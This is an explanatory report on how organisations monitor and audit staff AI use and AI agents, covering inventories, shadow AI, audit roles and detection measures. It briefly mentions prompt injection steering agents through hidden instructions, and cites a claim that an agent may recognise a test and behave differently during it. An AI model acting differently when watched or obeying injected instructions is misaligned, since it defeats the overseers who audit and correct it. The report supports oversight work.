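# Internal Monitoring and Audit of AI Use and AI Agents

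## What is being watched, and three ways of watching it

Internal monitoring and audit of AI is the work an organisation does to find out which AI tools its staff use and which AI software acts in its name, and to check that both stay within the limits it has set. Most of the methods are older than AI. Security teams have long kept logs of who opened which file, and auditors have long tested whether payroll and purchasing follow the rules. The difficulty comes from now having to check AI systems, some of which only answer questions while others send mail, change records or approve payments.

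### Staff use and agents

AI use means staff putting work into an AI tool, approved or not, and relying on what it returns. For example, an accountant might paste a contract into a chatbot and copy the summary into a memo. The contract may be confidential and the summary may be wrong, but the tool does not act on the company's systems directly, so the company's records change only when a person changes them.

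An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as sending mail, running code or changing records. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. It might read the customer database, pull figures from the finance system, fetch competitors' prices from the web, draw charts and email the result. The language model chooses the steps, their order and their number as it works. One run of an agent, from receiving a task to stopping, is an agent session, which AI laboratories often call a trajectory.

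To do any of this, an agent needs permissions, either through its own account or borrowed from an employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines agents as "identified and authorized software" that uses language models to interact with external resources, but many agents at work are neither identified nor authorised. Shadow AI is any AI tool or agent, including a chatbot, used in an organisation without its approval or knowledge. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that staff who have approved tools may still use personal accounts for some queries. An unapproved agent is worse than an unapproved chatbot because it can bring in more unapproved software. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), such an agent acts with its user's privileges and can install packages, write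 scripts, schedule tasks and configure other tools by itself.

Whether a product counts as AI use or as an AI agent can depend on a setting. A coding assistant that asks before every command leaves the decisions to a person, but the same assistant on automatic approval is an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent Claude Code. In the study, new users chose full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users granted more freedom. So a tool that IT approved as an assistant can become an agent over a few months without a new purchase or installation.

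### Why agents are harder to check than ordinary software

An ordinary program takes the same steps each time it gets the same input. An auditor who has seen an invoice system reject a duplicate can be fairly sure it will reject the next one, until somebody changes the code. The auditor can be much less sure that an AI agent will act the same way next time.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how consistently AI agents perform when they repeat the same task. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. One set of tasks involved web research and file handling, and the other simulated customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Where the models allowed it, they turned off the randomness in how a model picks its words. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where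 *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including some from mid-2026, and the larger models were often no more consistent than the small ones.

The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Order matters because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, a single database read is harmless, but a database read followed by an email to an outside address may be a leak. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, so variable behaviour need not be dangerous. But it does make one clean test session weak evidence about the next, so a checker needs many sessions where one used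 to be enough.

An agent's permissions can also change. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a versioned inventory of what each agent can do, calls this problem "agentic authority drift". Somebody connects a tool that can write to a database as well as read it, widens the agent's credentials, or drops an approval step that had become a formality. The model, the code and the list of software components all look the same, so an IT team that reviews only code releases would not notice that the agent can now do harm it could not do before.

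The supplier may change the model itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. One of them, the Chinese company DeepSeek, sold access under the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Five of the nine document a way for customers to pin a version, so that a name always leads to the same model. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in use is the one in its published safety tests. Suppliers can also change the filters around a model, or its standing instructions, without changing the model.

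It is harder to say how often this happens, because suppliers do not announce every change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested a cheap way to detect changes. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from 10 providers, asked for one fragment of text back, and recorded the probabilities the model gave its most likely answers. A lasting jump in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at 7 providers, a little under one per service per year. They found none at OpenAI, and 34 of the 37 involved models with openly downloadable weights. The method works only where a provider returns the probabilities, and a jump could come from new hardware as easily as from a new model. Such changes are probably a greater risk for a company that rents an open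 model from a hosting firm than for one that has pinned a version with a large developer, but neither can assume that a test from last year still describes its agent.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) states that an agent that has passed an audit may later behave differently from how it did in the audit because of updates, new tool connections or developers' modifications. In the worst case, an agent may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour during the test.

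### Monitoring, scheduled audits and incident-driven reviews

A control is any step an organisation takes to manage a risk, such as setting a spending limit or requiring a second signature. A planned control is a check that runs continuously or on a set date, whether or not anything seems wrong. Monitoring and scheduled audits are both planned controls, and people often confuse them.

Monitoring is continuous or frequent checking of activity records by those who run or secure the systems. In NIST's glossary entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), uses the term similarly for automated testing, with daily tests for duplicate payments and monthly scans for missing software patches. The checker may be a person,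 a fixed rule or a model-based monitor, which is an AI model that reads records of agent sessions and flags those that look wrong.

A scheduled audit is a periodic, independent test of whether controls are well designed and whether they have worked over a period (operating effectiveness). A rule that a manager must approve every payment may be well designed, but only a test across some months of real payments will show whether the manager clicks "approve" on everything. The IIA describes the usual approach as retrospective, with tests on a cycle that may come months after the events. Auditors can shorten that lag by running their own automated tests all year, but the guide warns them against taking ownership of the monitoring, because they would then be auditing their own work.

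An incident-driven review is an investigation prompted by harm, a complaint or a report. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a typical case. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. Nobody at the company notices a problem until the next day, when the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The company then has to work out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

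### One failure on a timeline

The company in this example and its figures are invented. It has 3,000 staff, 40 approved agents and 100,000 agent sessions a month. One agent checks purchase requests, a case adapted from an opinion piece in Gulf News. When the auditors tested it in January, it could only recommend exceptions to the purchasing rules, and a person approved them. In March the purchasing department, happy with the recommendations, let the agent approve exceptions under €5,000 by itself. Nobody repeated the test, so the January result is still accurate for what the auditors tested but doesn't cover the approvals the agent now makes.

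On 2 April a supplier splits a €12,000 order into three requests of €4,000. The agent approves each one in a separate session, and the supplier keeps using this gap. Five dates then matter: when the failure starts, when a record first shows a trace of it, when someone is first alerted, when someone decides what to do, and when the harm stops. The later dates depend on which check catches the failure first.

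| Point on the timeline | A weekly check of approvals by supplier (monitoring) | A complaint from a rival supplier (incident-driven review) | The next yearly test (scheduled audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure starts | 2 April | 2 April | 2 April |
| First trace in a record | 2 April | 2 April | 2 April |
| First alert | 9 April | 15 June | 12 January |
| Someone decides | 10 April | 16 June | 13 January |
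| Harm stops | 11 April | 17 June | 14 January |

The last two rows are a day apart because IT needs a day to remove the agent's approval right. On the monitoring route, a day also passes between the alert and the decision, because the alert waits in a queue for triage, which sorts alerts by seriousness and determines who handles each one and how fast. Dates will differ at real companies, and an audit that happened to fall in late March would have been faster than every other route in the table.

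The table leaves out the period between the March change and 2 April, when the agent had a power that no test had covered but no harm had yet occurred. Monitoring that raises an alert whenever an agent's permissions change could have caught the problem then, and so could an audit. An incident-driven review could not, since it needs an incident, but it is useful afterwards for working out how many split orders went through and why nobody had tested the new power. All three methods depend on the first trace. If the agent's approvals leave no usable record, the weekly check has nothing to add up, the auditor has nothing to sample, and the reviewer has to rely on people's memories.

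### Five measures

Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until someone who can act on it learns of it. In the example, the delay with the weekly check is 8 days, because the purchasing manager reads the alert on 10 April and an unread alert does not count as detection. The delay is 74 days if the company waits for the complaint and 285 days if it waits for the audit.

Coverage is the share of AI tools, agents or sessions whose activity the organisation records and checks. If the invented company collects records from 30 of its 40 approved agents, its agent coverage is 75 percent, but its session coverage may be far lower if the other ten handle most sessions. Any shadow AI is outside the 40, so it lowers true coverage further.

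Recall is the share of real failures that a check flags. A check that flags 15 of 20 failures has a recall of 75 percent. In live use nobody has the full list of failures, so testers usually have to plant some and count how many the check flags.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that a check flags by mistake. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real failures. A check can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision when real failures are rare. For example, with 100,000 sessions a month, nearly all of them harmless, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces about 1,000 false alerts.

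## What IT, information security and internal audit each do

Most larger organisations divide the checking of AI among three departments. IT approves AI tools and agents, configures them and keeps a list of them. Information security watches for misuse, leaks and intrusions, and responds to them. Internal audit independently tests whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports to the board. In this report's hypothetical company, one department gave the purchasing agent its approval rights, and the others did not find out.

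### The three departments at work

IT decides whether the organisation may use a tool and with what settings. For an agent, this means giving it an account, connecting it to other systems, choosing which actions it may take without human approval, and pinning the model version where the supplier allows it. The list of agents needs to include each agent's owner and permissions, since the permissions can expand while the agent's name stays the same.

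Information security works from records of logins, commands and data leaving the company. Agents make these records harder to interpret because an agent can do damage through a valid account that nobody has stolen. An outsider can also steer an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The team investigates suspicious activity, limits the damage and, in some companies, has the authority to halt an agent.

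Internal audit mostly checks what the other departments report about themselves. If IT lists 40 agents, an auditor can search the company's card payments for AI services that are not on the list. If information security promises to read every serious alert within a day, the auditor can check when each one in a sample was read.

The board usually hears from the auditors through an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee accounts and controls. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, produced with the audit-software company Optro, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit. It found that 85 percent answer to a board, an audit committee or a similar body, which approves their plan and sets their pay. For day-to-day matters such as expenses, most of those at publicly traded and privately held companies answer to the chief financial officer. Purchasing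 is often part of finance too, so an auditor who criticises the purchasing agent may be criticising the chief financial officer's own department.

### The three lines model

The usual model for this division of work is the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which revised and renamed its older "three lines of defence" in 2020. People in first-line roles deliver the organisation's products and services, or support those who do, and manage the risks involved. People in second-line roles provide expertise on risk, and monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board and management independent advice and assurance, meaning a tested opinion on whether controls work. The board oversees all three lines.

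In the example, the head of purchasing is the agent's business owner and has a first-line role. IT also has a first-line role when it sets up the agent's account. Risk, legal and privacy staff are mostly second line. They assess a tool before approval, read the supplier's contract, and ask what personal data the tool will handle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects some of their independence from the business. Under it, a data protection officer reports to the highest level of management and may not hold other duties that conflict with the role.

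Information security is harder to place because it can do both first-line and second-line work. Staff who block uploads to unapproved chatbots are running a control, which is first-line work, while colleagues who write the security policy and question IT about its settings are doing second-line work. The model allows this because it classifies roles, and each organisation decides how to divide them among its departments.

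In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line. That criticism probably applies to AI too. Assigning a privacy officer to question an agent doesn't give the officer the standing to delay it when the sales director wants it by Friday.

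### What each can see, and how the March change got through

If the purchasing department administers its own software, as many departments do, while IT manages the agent's account, purchasing could raise the agent's limit without asking anyone.

| Who | What they see well | What they tend to miss | What they saw of the March change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing (business owner) | Whether an order makes sense, and what the agent is for | What the agent could do in other systems, and how someone might abuse it | Everything, as a way to save time |
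| IT | Accounts, connections, settings and versions | Whether a permitted action is a sensible one | Nothing, because the account did not change |
| Information security | Logins and data movements across all systems | A wrong decision made through a valid account | Normal activity from a known agent |
| Risk, legal and privacy | The law, the contract and the purpose they approved | How staff use the tool after approval | Nothing, because their approval covered recommendations only |
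| Internal audit | Any record it asks for, from any department, side by side | Whatever has happened since its last test | Nothing until the following January |

Every record in that table was correct. IT's list had the right agent with the right account, and information security had no intrusion to report. But nobody was responsible for checking whether the agent still did only what the company had approved. That check required comparing purchasing's record of the new limit with the risk team's record of the old approval.

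Failures of this kind seem to be common. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) reports a Sapio Research survey of 1,000 senior leaders in IT, operations and transformation. Forty percent of large companies had had an AI-related compliance or governance problem in the past year, and the leaders blamed process problems, at least in part, for 84 percent of the incidents. The researchers attribute this to companies putting AI into workflows built around people. Approvals and handoffs were designed for a person to handle each step, so when AI does the work, checks come at the wrong point and work changes hands without a written record. The 84 percent reflects the leaders' opinions about their own companies, though it fits the purchasing case well.

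The simplest fix is to require a new approval whenever an agent is to be given wider powers. The business owner tells IT before the change, IT updates the list, and the risk team reviews again the purpose it approved. Because the rule slows people down, they will be tempted to call every change a minor setting. It therefore helps to list the changes that always need approval, such as moving from reading to writing, moving from recommending to deciding, or gaining any power over money.

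### Why auditors must not design or run what they test

If the auditors had helped purchasing in March and suggested the €5,000 limit themselves, they would check at the next audit that the agent stays under it. The agent would pass, because it splits purchases into orders of €4,000. People who choose a rule tend to check whether others follow it and forget to ask whether the rule is good. They also have a reason to judge it leniently, so the board would no longer get a report from people with no stake in the result.

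Under the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, an auditor's objectivity counts as impaired for any activity the auditor was responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the head of audit also runs another function, someone outside internal audit must oversee the audits of that function.

That second provision matters because many audit heads also run other functions. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, 86 percent did; 34 percent ran enterprise risk management and 27 percent ran compliance. If the risk team reviewed the purchasing agent before launch and the head of audit runs that team, the head of audit can't judge the review.

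There is also a good argument for involving auditors before launch, when missing controls are easy to add. An auditor who arrives a year later may only be able to document the losses. The IIA's *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance*, a 2025 article sponsored by the audit-software firm DataSnipper, describes the office-supplies company ODP, whose head of audit sits on its AI governance committee. It also cites advice from the accounting firm PwC that auditors should know about design and deployment plans, especially for high-risk AI. The IIA (2026) and AuditBoard (now Optro) surveyed more than 370 audit leaders about AI-enabled fraud and found that 51 percent were already advising management on AI governance or policy.

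The Standards permit advice as long as auditors take on no management responsibility. An auditor can point out that the agent has no check for split orders, but purchasing decides whether to add one and runs it. Auditors can also sit on the AI committee on those terms, but the head of audit should not vote to approve an agent that the audit team will later test. Auditors who advised on an agent should also leave the later test to colleagues, which is harder in a small team.

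### Organisations without an audit function

Many audit teams are small. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, nonprofits with up to 5,000 staff averaged 4.3 full-time auditors, and privately held companies of that size averaged 4.7. Many firms, charities and schools have no full-time auditors, and one person or an outside contractor may handle both IT and information security.

Such an organisation can still keep the most useful part of the three lines model, which is that nobody checks their own work. If the IT contractor gives an agent its rights, the finance manager can review the list of agents and their rights every quarter and ask each agent's owner whether it still needs them. The finance manager doesn't need to understand language models to notice that an agent can now approve payments. The results should go to the organisation's owner, director or trustees without passing through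 the contractor.

A small organisation can get its independent test by hiring an outside auditor for a few days a year or trading reviews with a similar organisation. Suppliers' security reports are of limited help because they cover the supplier's own controls. They would not have shown that a customer had let its agent approve its own exceptions. It is often cheaper to reduce what needs checking by running fewer agents with narrower rights and leaving payments to a person.

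### What the main frameworks ask of each role

Two of the main frameworks come from the IIA: the Global Internal Audit Standards and the Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework, guidance that the IIA rewrote in 2024. The other two are for whole organisations. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and outside bodies can certify that a company complies with it.

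| Framework | Board and executives | Staff who choose, run and secure the AI | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Internal Audit Standards | Approve the audit mandate and plan, and protect the auditors' independence | Give auditors access and respond to findings | Base the plan on a risk assessment at least once a year, and report to the board |
| AI Auditing Framework | Oversee AI strategy and its risks | Manage AI risks and run the controls | Give independent assurance and advice on both |
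| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Keep an inventory, write down who does what, and assign people to switch systems off | Bring experts who did not build the system, or outside assessors, into regular assessments |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Set an AI policy, assign responsibilities and review the results | Assess risks and effects, monitor systems and keep event logs | Audit at planned intervals, with impartial auditors |

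The frameworks differ most on independence. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a trained employee from another team can do the internal audit, so smaller organisations do not need an internal audit department. The IIA's Standards require internal auditors to have a mandate from the board and to be independent of management.

NIST and ISO also leave each organisation to decide which department does what. COBIT 2019, a framework for managing IT from the professional association ISACA, has charts that mark who is responsible and who is accountable for each practice, with separate columns for roles such as business process owner, head of information security and audit. COBIT 2019 predates today's agents, so a company has to add rows for tasks such as widening an agent's rights. The 2013 internal control framework from COSO, a group of accounting and audit bodies, distinguishes ongoing evaluations, which are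 part of daily operations, from separate evaluations done at intervals. These correspond closely to monitoring and scheduled audits.

Guidance written for agents is newer and thinner. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The IIA's Singapore branch and the accounting firm KPMG launched a playbook on governing agents in May 2026. *Companies need to govern AI risks as adoption outpaces oversight* (Pathmanathan, 2026) reports that the playbook recommends, among other things, a single framework covering both AI risk and AI security, so that departments stop working from separate ones. That would have put purchasing's new limit and the risk team's old approval under the same set of rules, although someone would still have had to compare them. The IIA has also added questionnaires for management,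 risk managers, audit committees and boards to its AI Auditing Framework (IIA Belgium, *IIA AI Knowledge Center*, 2026). An organisation can ask each group about the same topic and see where their answers disagree.

### How many organisations audit their AI

Figures for 2026 on AI audits range from about 6 percent to 77 percent. Loupe's *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (2026) reports that 77 percent of internal audit functions have AI assessments in their plans. The low figure comes from a Japanese survey by Abitus, a company that sells courses in internal audit and AI audit. ITmedia's *AIリスク監査の実施、わずか5.7％* (2026) reports that 5.7 percent of the survey's respondents had already audited AI risk and another 7.6 percent planned to within a year, although 56.3 percent expected AI to become a more important risk.

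The two surveys asked about different things in different places, so both numbers could be right. A single review of one policy may be enough to put AI into an audit plan, and the planned work may not have been completed. Neither number shows how much of an organisation's AI the auditors examined.

Surveys suggest that internal audit puts modest effort into AI. Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27* covers 797 heads of audit and senior auditors in Europe, including the UK. They ranked digital disruption, a category that includes AI, second of 16 risks. They ranked it last for how well their organisations manage it, twelfth for how adequate audit coverage is, and first for planned increases in coverage. In the North American survey, the typical audit plan gave 9 percent to cybersecurity and 8 percent to other IT. AI had no category of its own, so any AI audits were counted under those or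 other categories. Both surveys come from bodies that represent auditors, who benefit from findings that organisations need more auditing. But the European respondents were also criticising their own plans, which makes the gap between the risk and its audit coverage more believable.

There is less evidence on whether organisations test their AI policies. Klokner (2026) reports in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations now have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Of these figures, the Japanese 5.7 percent comes closest to measuring how many organisations test their policies, but it covers audits of AI risk in general.

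Some AI errors get past the people meant to catch them. Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards* describes a survey by Workiva, which sells financial-reporting software, of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals and 367 institutional investors. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 26 percent of the executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Yet 84 percent were somewhat or very confident in AI output in an annual report even without human review. The 26 percent may well be too low, since a company that never audits its AI has no such findings to report.

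### Auditors' own use of AI

Many more internal audit functions use AI in their own work than audit their company's AI. In a Gartner (2026) webinar poll of 161 audit heads, 93 percent reported some AI use in their functions, while 60 percent had no formal AI strategy. Help Net Security's *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (2026) describes a group of 743 respondents, of whom 60 percent used AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, but only 30 percent used it for audit testing.

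Optro's *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Of the 145 people who answered its questions on AI, 41 percent worked in functions that routinely use generative AI and 8 percent in functions that routinely use agents. Optro, which sells AI tools to auditors, presents the low figures as a sign that internal audit needs to catch up.

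Using AI to draft audit reports is separate from auditing the organisation's AI, such as a purchasing agent. The two overlap only when auditors use AI to do the testing. Someone outside the audit team then has to check the auditors' tool, because it is also part of the organisation's AI use.

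## Finding the AI tools and agents in use

Monitoring covers only the agents that IT knows about, and auditors usually draw their samples from IT's inventory. Every later check is limited by what that inventory includes, and many organisations don't have one. A Gulf News article cites a survey of more than 800 leaders in IT, risk and compliance, commissioned by the writer's own organisation. Only 34 percent said their organisations keep a formal inventory of AI models.

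No single record contains every AI tool, so IT has to combine several. The invented company could build its first inventory from seven.

### Where to look

Companies usually start with web traffic. Many route it through a proxy, a server that logs which sites each computer contacts, and IT can compare the log with a catalogue of known AI services. This works well for chatbots that staff open in a browser, but less well for agents. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the log shows a connection to an AI provider but not which program made it, so an approved application and an employee's own script look the same. Microsoft's discovery product can find only the applications in its catalogue, which lists more than 31,000. Proxy logs also miss models that run entirely on a laptop, personal phones on a mobile network, and often laptops used outside the office.

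Many AI tools let staff sign in with their work account and give the tool access to their mail, calendar or files. The company's identity system records each of these sign-in grants, including the person, the app and what the app can access. A grant can stay open long after the person has forgotten the tool, and attackers can use it. Security Point Break (2026) describes how attackers compromised Drift, a platform owned by the software company Salesloft, and stole sign-in tokens through its connection to Salesforce, a customer database. The security company Zscaler suffered a data breach this way, although nobody had broken into its own infrastructure.

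Grants don't cover tools that staff sign up for with a private email address, which seems to be more common. *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) quotes Verizon's annual breach report, which found that 67 percent of users access AI services on company devices through non-corporate accounts.

Most IT departments can also list the programs and browser extensions on staff computers. Commercial agents are easy to find there. On a test machine in *Detecting Shadow AI*, the coding agent Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence the researchers looked for, including installed files, settings and a history folder. A home-made agent, written as a short script, showed only a connection to an AI provider and a command window, and both disappeared when it stopped. Agents' settings files are also worth collecting because they often list the outside tools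 the agents can use.

Scanning for programs that behave like agents may find home-made ones, but it can also flag ordinary software that behaves the same way. In one test, researchers built 12 imitation agents, along with ordinary programs that did the same things but contacted a service with no AI behind it. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged all the lookalikes. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. But only about one scan in three caught an agent that worked on and off. Hourly scans would probably catch such an agent within a day if it ran all day, but would usually miss a script that runs for one minute each morning. These results come from one Windows computer, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

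Agents that staff build in the company's cloud account run on rented servers and may leave no trace on a laptop. IT can list the AI services switched on in each account, the bills for them, and the access keys, which are long passwords that programs use. A recently used key that nobody recognises is worth investigating. But if several programs share a key, IT can't tell from the key which of them is the agent. The lists may also miss cloud accounts that departments opened themselves.

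Expense claims can reveal paid AI accounts and subscriptions, although staff may have filed them under "productivity software". Free tools don't appear in expense claims. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among those who used AI at work, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer.

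Supplier contracts matter because software that the company has already approved may contain AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), on critical infrastructure, lists AI features embedded in enterprise platforms among the things that reduce an organisation's visibility. If a personnel system gains an AI assistant in a routine update, the change may not add a website to the proxy log, a program, an access grant or an expense. IT therefore has to read the release notes and administrator settings. It also has to ask each supplier which features use AI, whether they are on by default, and whether they can change records or only answer questions.

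That leaves personal phones and laptops, where the only practical method is to ask, but people under-report their AI use. *Underreporting of AI use* describes a survey that asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, one of the researchers says that about 60 percent admitted using AI themselves, while they put the figure for other people at almost 90 percent. Some of that gap may come from students overestimating their peers' use. This hardly matters for an inventory, since IT mainly needs the names of tools and can follow them up. "Which AI tools do people in your team use?" is therefore a better question than "Which do you use?", and a promise not to punish people for their answers should help.

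Managers may know about unapproved AI tools, so they are worth asking separately. *Lurking in the shadows*, in Journal of Accountancy, reports a 2025 survey in which three-quarters of staff who used unapproved AI had shared possibly sensitive information with it. Of those employees, 57 percent said their direct managers knew about the tools and supported their use.

Scanning staff computers is a form of staff monitoring, which the law may restrict. In France, employers must tell staff beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. *Detecting Shadow AI* recommends collecting the names of tools but never what people type.

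### What each entry needs

IT then merges the seven lists into one, with a single entry per tool and a note of which lists it came from. A chatbot may need only an owner, an approval status and the kinds of data staff may put into it. An agent needs more. The purchasing agent's entry, as it should have looked after the March change, might be:

| Field | Purchasing agent | Changes that should prompt a new check |
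|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of purchasing | The owner leaves or changes job |
| Purpose | Compare requests with the purchasing rules and handle exceptions | A new kind of task, or new standing instructions |
| Permissions | Read requests; approve exceptions under €5,000 since March | A new power, a higher limit or a dropped approval step |
| Data reached | Purchase requests, supplier records, prices | A new data source, or more sensitive data in an old one |
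| Model and version | Supplier, model name, pinned version | A new version or supplier, or the end of the pin |
| Last test | January; recommendations only | A failed test, or any change in the rows above |
| How to switch it off | IT disables its account, within a day | A new account or key, or a change in who can do it |

With both in one entry, the mismatch between the agent's permissions and its last test is easy to see.

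The size of the check should fit the change. A new owner might only need to read the entry and confirm it. After a new model version, IT can rerun a fixed set of test requests and compare the answers with the old ones. A new power needs a new approval and a test that includes attempts to get round the limit, such as splitting an order. New instructions also count as a change because, as the Gulf News piece points out, they can alter how an agent interprets the same request.

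Owners will forget to report some changes. IT can catch many of them with a nightly script that compares each agent's live settings with its entry and alerts someone to any difference. For the purchasing agent, the script would have to read the purchasing department's own software, where the limit is set. The seven lists also need updating, perhaps every month for the automatic ones and every six months for staff questions and contracts.

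### Estimating what is still missing

Even a careful search misses some tools. IT can estimate how many by comparing two lists and counting the tools that appear on both, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the company's network logs show 120 AI tools, its sign-in grants show 80, and 40 tools appear in both. The logs caught 40 of the 80 tools with grants, which is half. If they also catch half of all the tools in use, then 120 is half of the total:

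120 × 80 / 40 = 240

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 different tools, so about 80 are still missing and the company has found about two-thirds of its tools. With an overlap of 40, chance alone could move the estimate by about 40 in either direction.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that a tool with a sign-in grant is no more and no less likely than any other tool to appear in the network logs. This is often false, because popular tools tend to appear in both lists and obscure ones in neither. The same counts could come from a company with far more than 240 tools:

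| | Really in use | In network logs | In sign-in grants | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular tools | 100 | 75 | 48 | 36 |
| Obscure tools | 360 | 45 | 32 | 4 |
| All tools | 460 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The formula still gives 240, little more than half the true number. When two sources tend to find the same tools, they overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes tools that neither source could record, such as a chatbot on a private phone.

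Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If the logs list a web address and the grants list a company name, IT may count one tool as two. Missing 10 of the 40 matches this way would raise the estimate from 240 to 320. IT should standardize the names before comparing the lists, and take both lists from the same months.

A third list, such as expense claims, gives a rough test of the estimate of 240. If the company has found two-thirds of its AI tools and expense claims contain 30, about 20 of those 30 should already be in the inventory. If only 10 are, the estimate is probably far too low. Expense claims miss free tools, so a match would not fully confirm the estimate.

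*Detecting Shadow AI* cites a vendor's study of its own customers, which found that security teams knew of roughly a third of the AI in use. These customers had bought the vendor's discovery product, so they may have had more hidden AI than most. The vendor also has a commercial interest in reporting a low figure.

### How common shadow AI is, and what it costs

Published figures on shadow AI vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells IT incident software, in which two-thirds of office professionals had used AI tools for work despite thinking the tools were not permitted. Dynamic Business reports the highest figure,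 from an early 2026 survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries by the research and advisory firm Gartner. Among those with company AI, 88 percent also used personal AI tools for work. Some of their employers may allow this, so the figure does not measure rule-breaking.

Verizon, which sells security services, says in its 2026 breach report that 45 percent of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), instead gives 45 percent as the share who use unapproved "shadow AI". The report's wording is the safer one to use.

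The most quoted cost figures come from the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which IBM (2026) sponsored, analysed and published, using research by the Ponemon Institute. It covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* summarises its findings on shadow AI. Security incidents involving shadow AI reached 43 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Breaches that involved it cost $5.39 million on average, up from $4.63 million. About half of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, 42 percent disrupted operations, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine. Only 29 percent of the organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34 percent.

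Breaches involving shadow AI cost about 8 percent more than the average breach of any kind, which cost $4.99 million. Their cost rose by 16 percent in a year, but the cost of all breaches rose by 12 percent, so most of the increase was probably not specific to shadow AI. The 2025 report gave a larger extra cost of $670,000 per breach, but that was for organisations with high levels of shadow AI, so the two figures don't show that the extra cost fell.

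The extra cost can't simply be attributed to shadow AI, because an organisation that doesn't know which tools its staff use may be careless in other ways that make a breach expensive. ComplexDiscovery also notes that the sample is not statistical, that Ponemon extrapolated the costs rather than taking them from accounts, and that IBM sells the kinds of security products the findings favour. Since every organisation in the study had a breach, the 43 percent figure doesn't measure how often shadow AI causes one.

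### What happens when an organisation bans AI

Staff often still have a reason to use a banned tool, but no reason to tell IT about it. If they switch to a private phone or laptop, their use no longer appears in the proxy logs, sign-in grants or software lists. The inventory then shows fewer banned tools, and IT may conclude that the ban worked.

Surveys suggest that some employees would keep using AI after a ban. Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports a survey of 1,017 US desk workers by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, in which 28.3 percent said they would keep using AI and another 14.5 percent said they might. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports that nearly a third of respondents would continue using it even if they could face discipline. People don't always do what they tell a survey, and these answers also suggest that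 more than half would stop. A ban may well reduce total use while making the remaining use harder to find.

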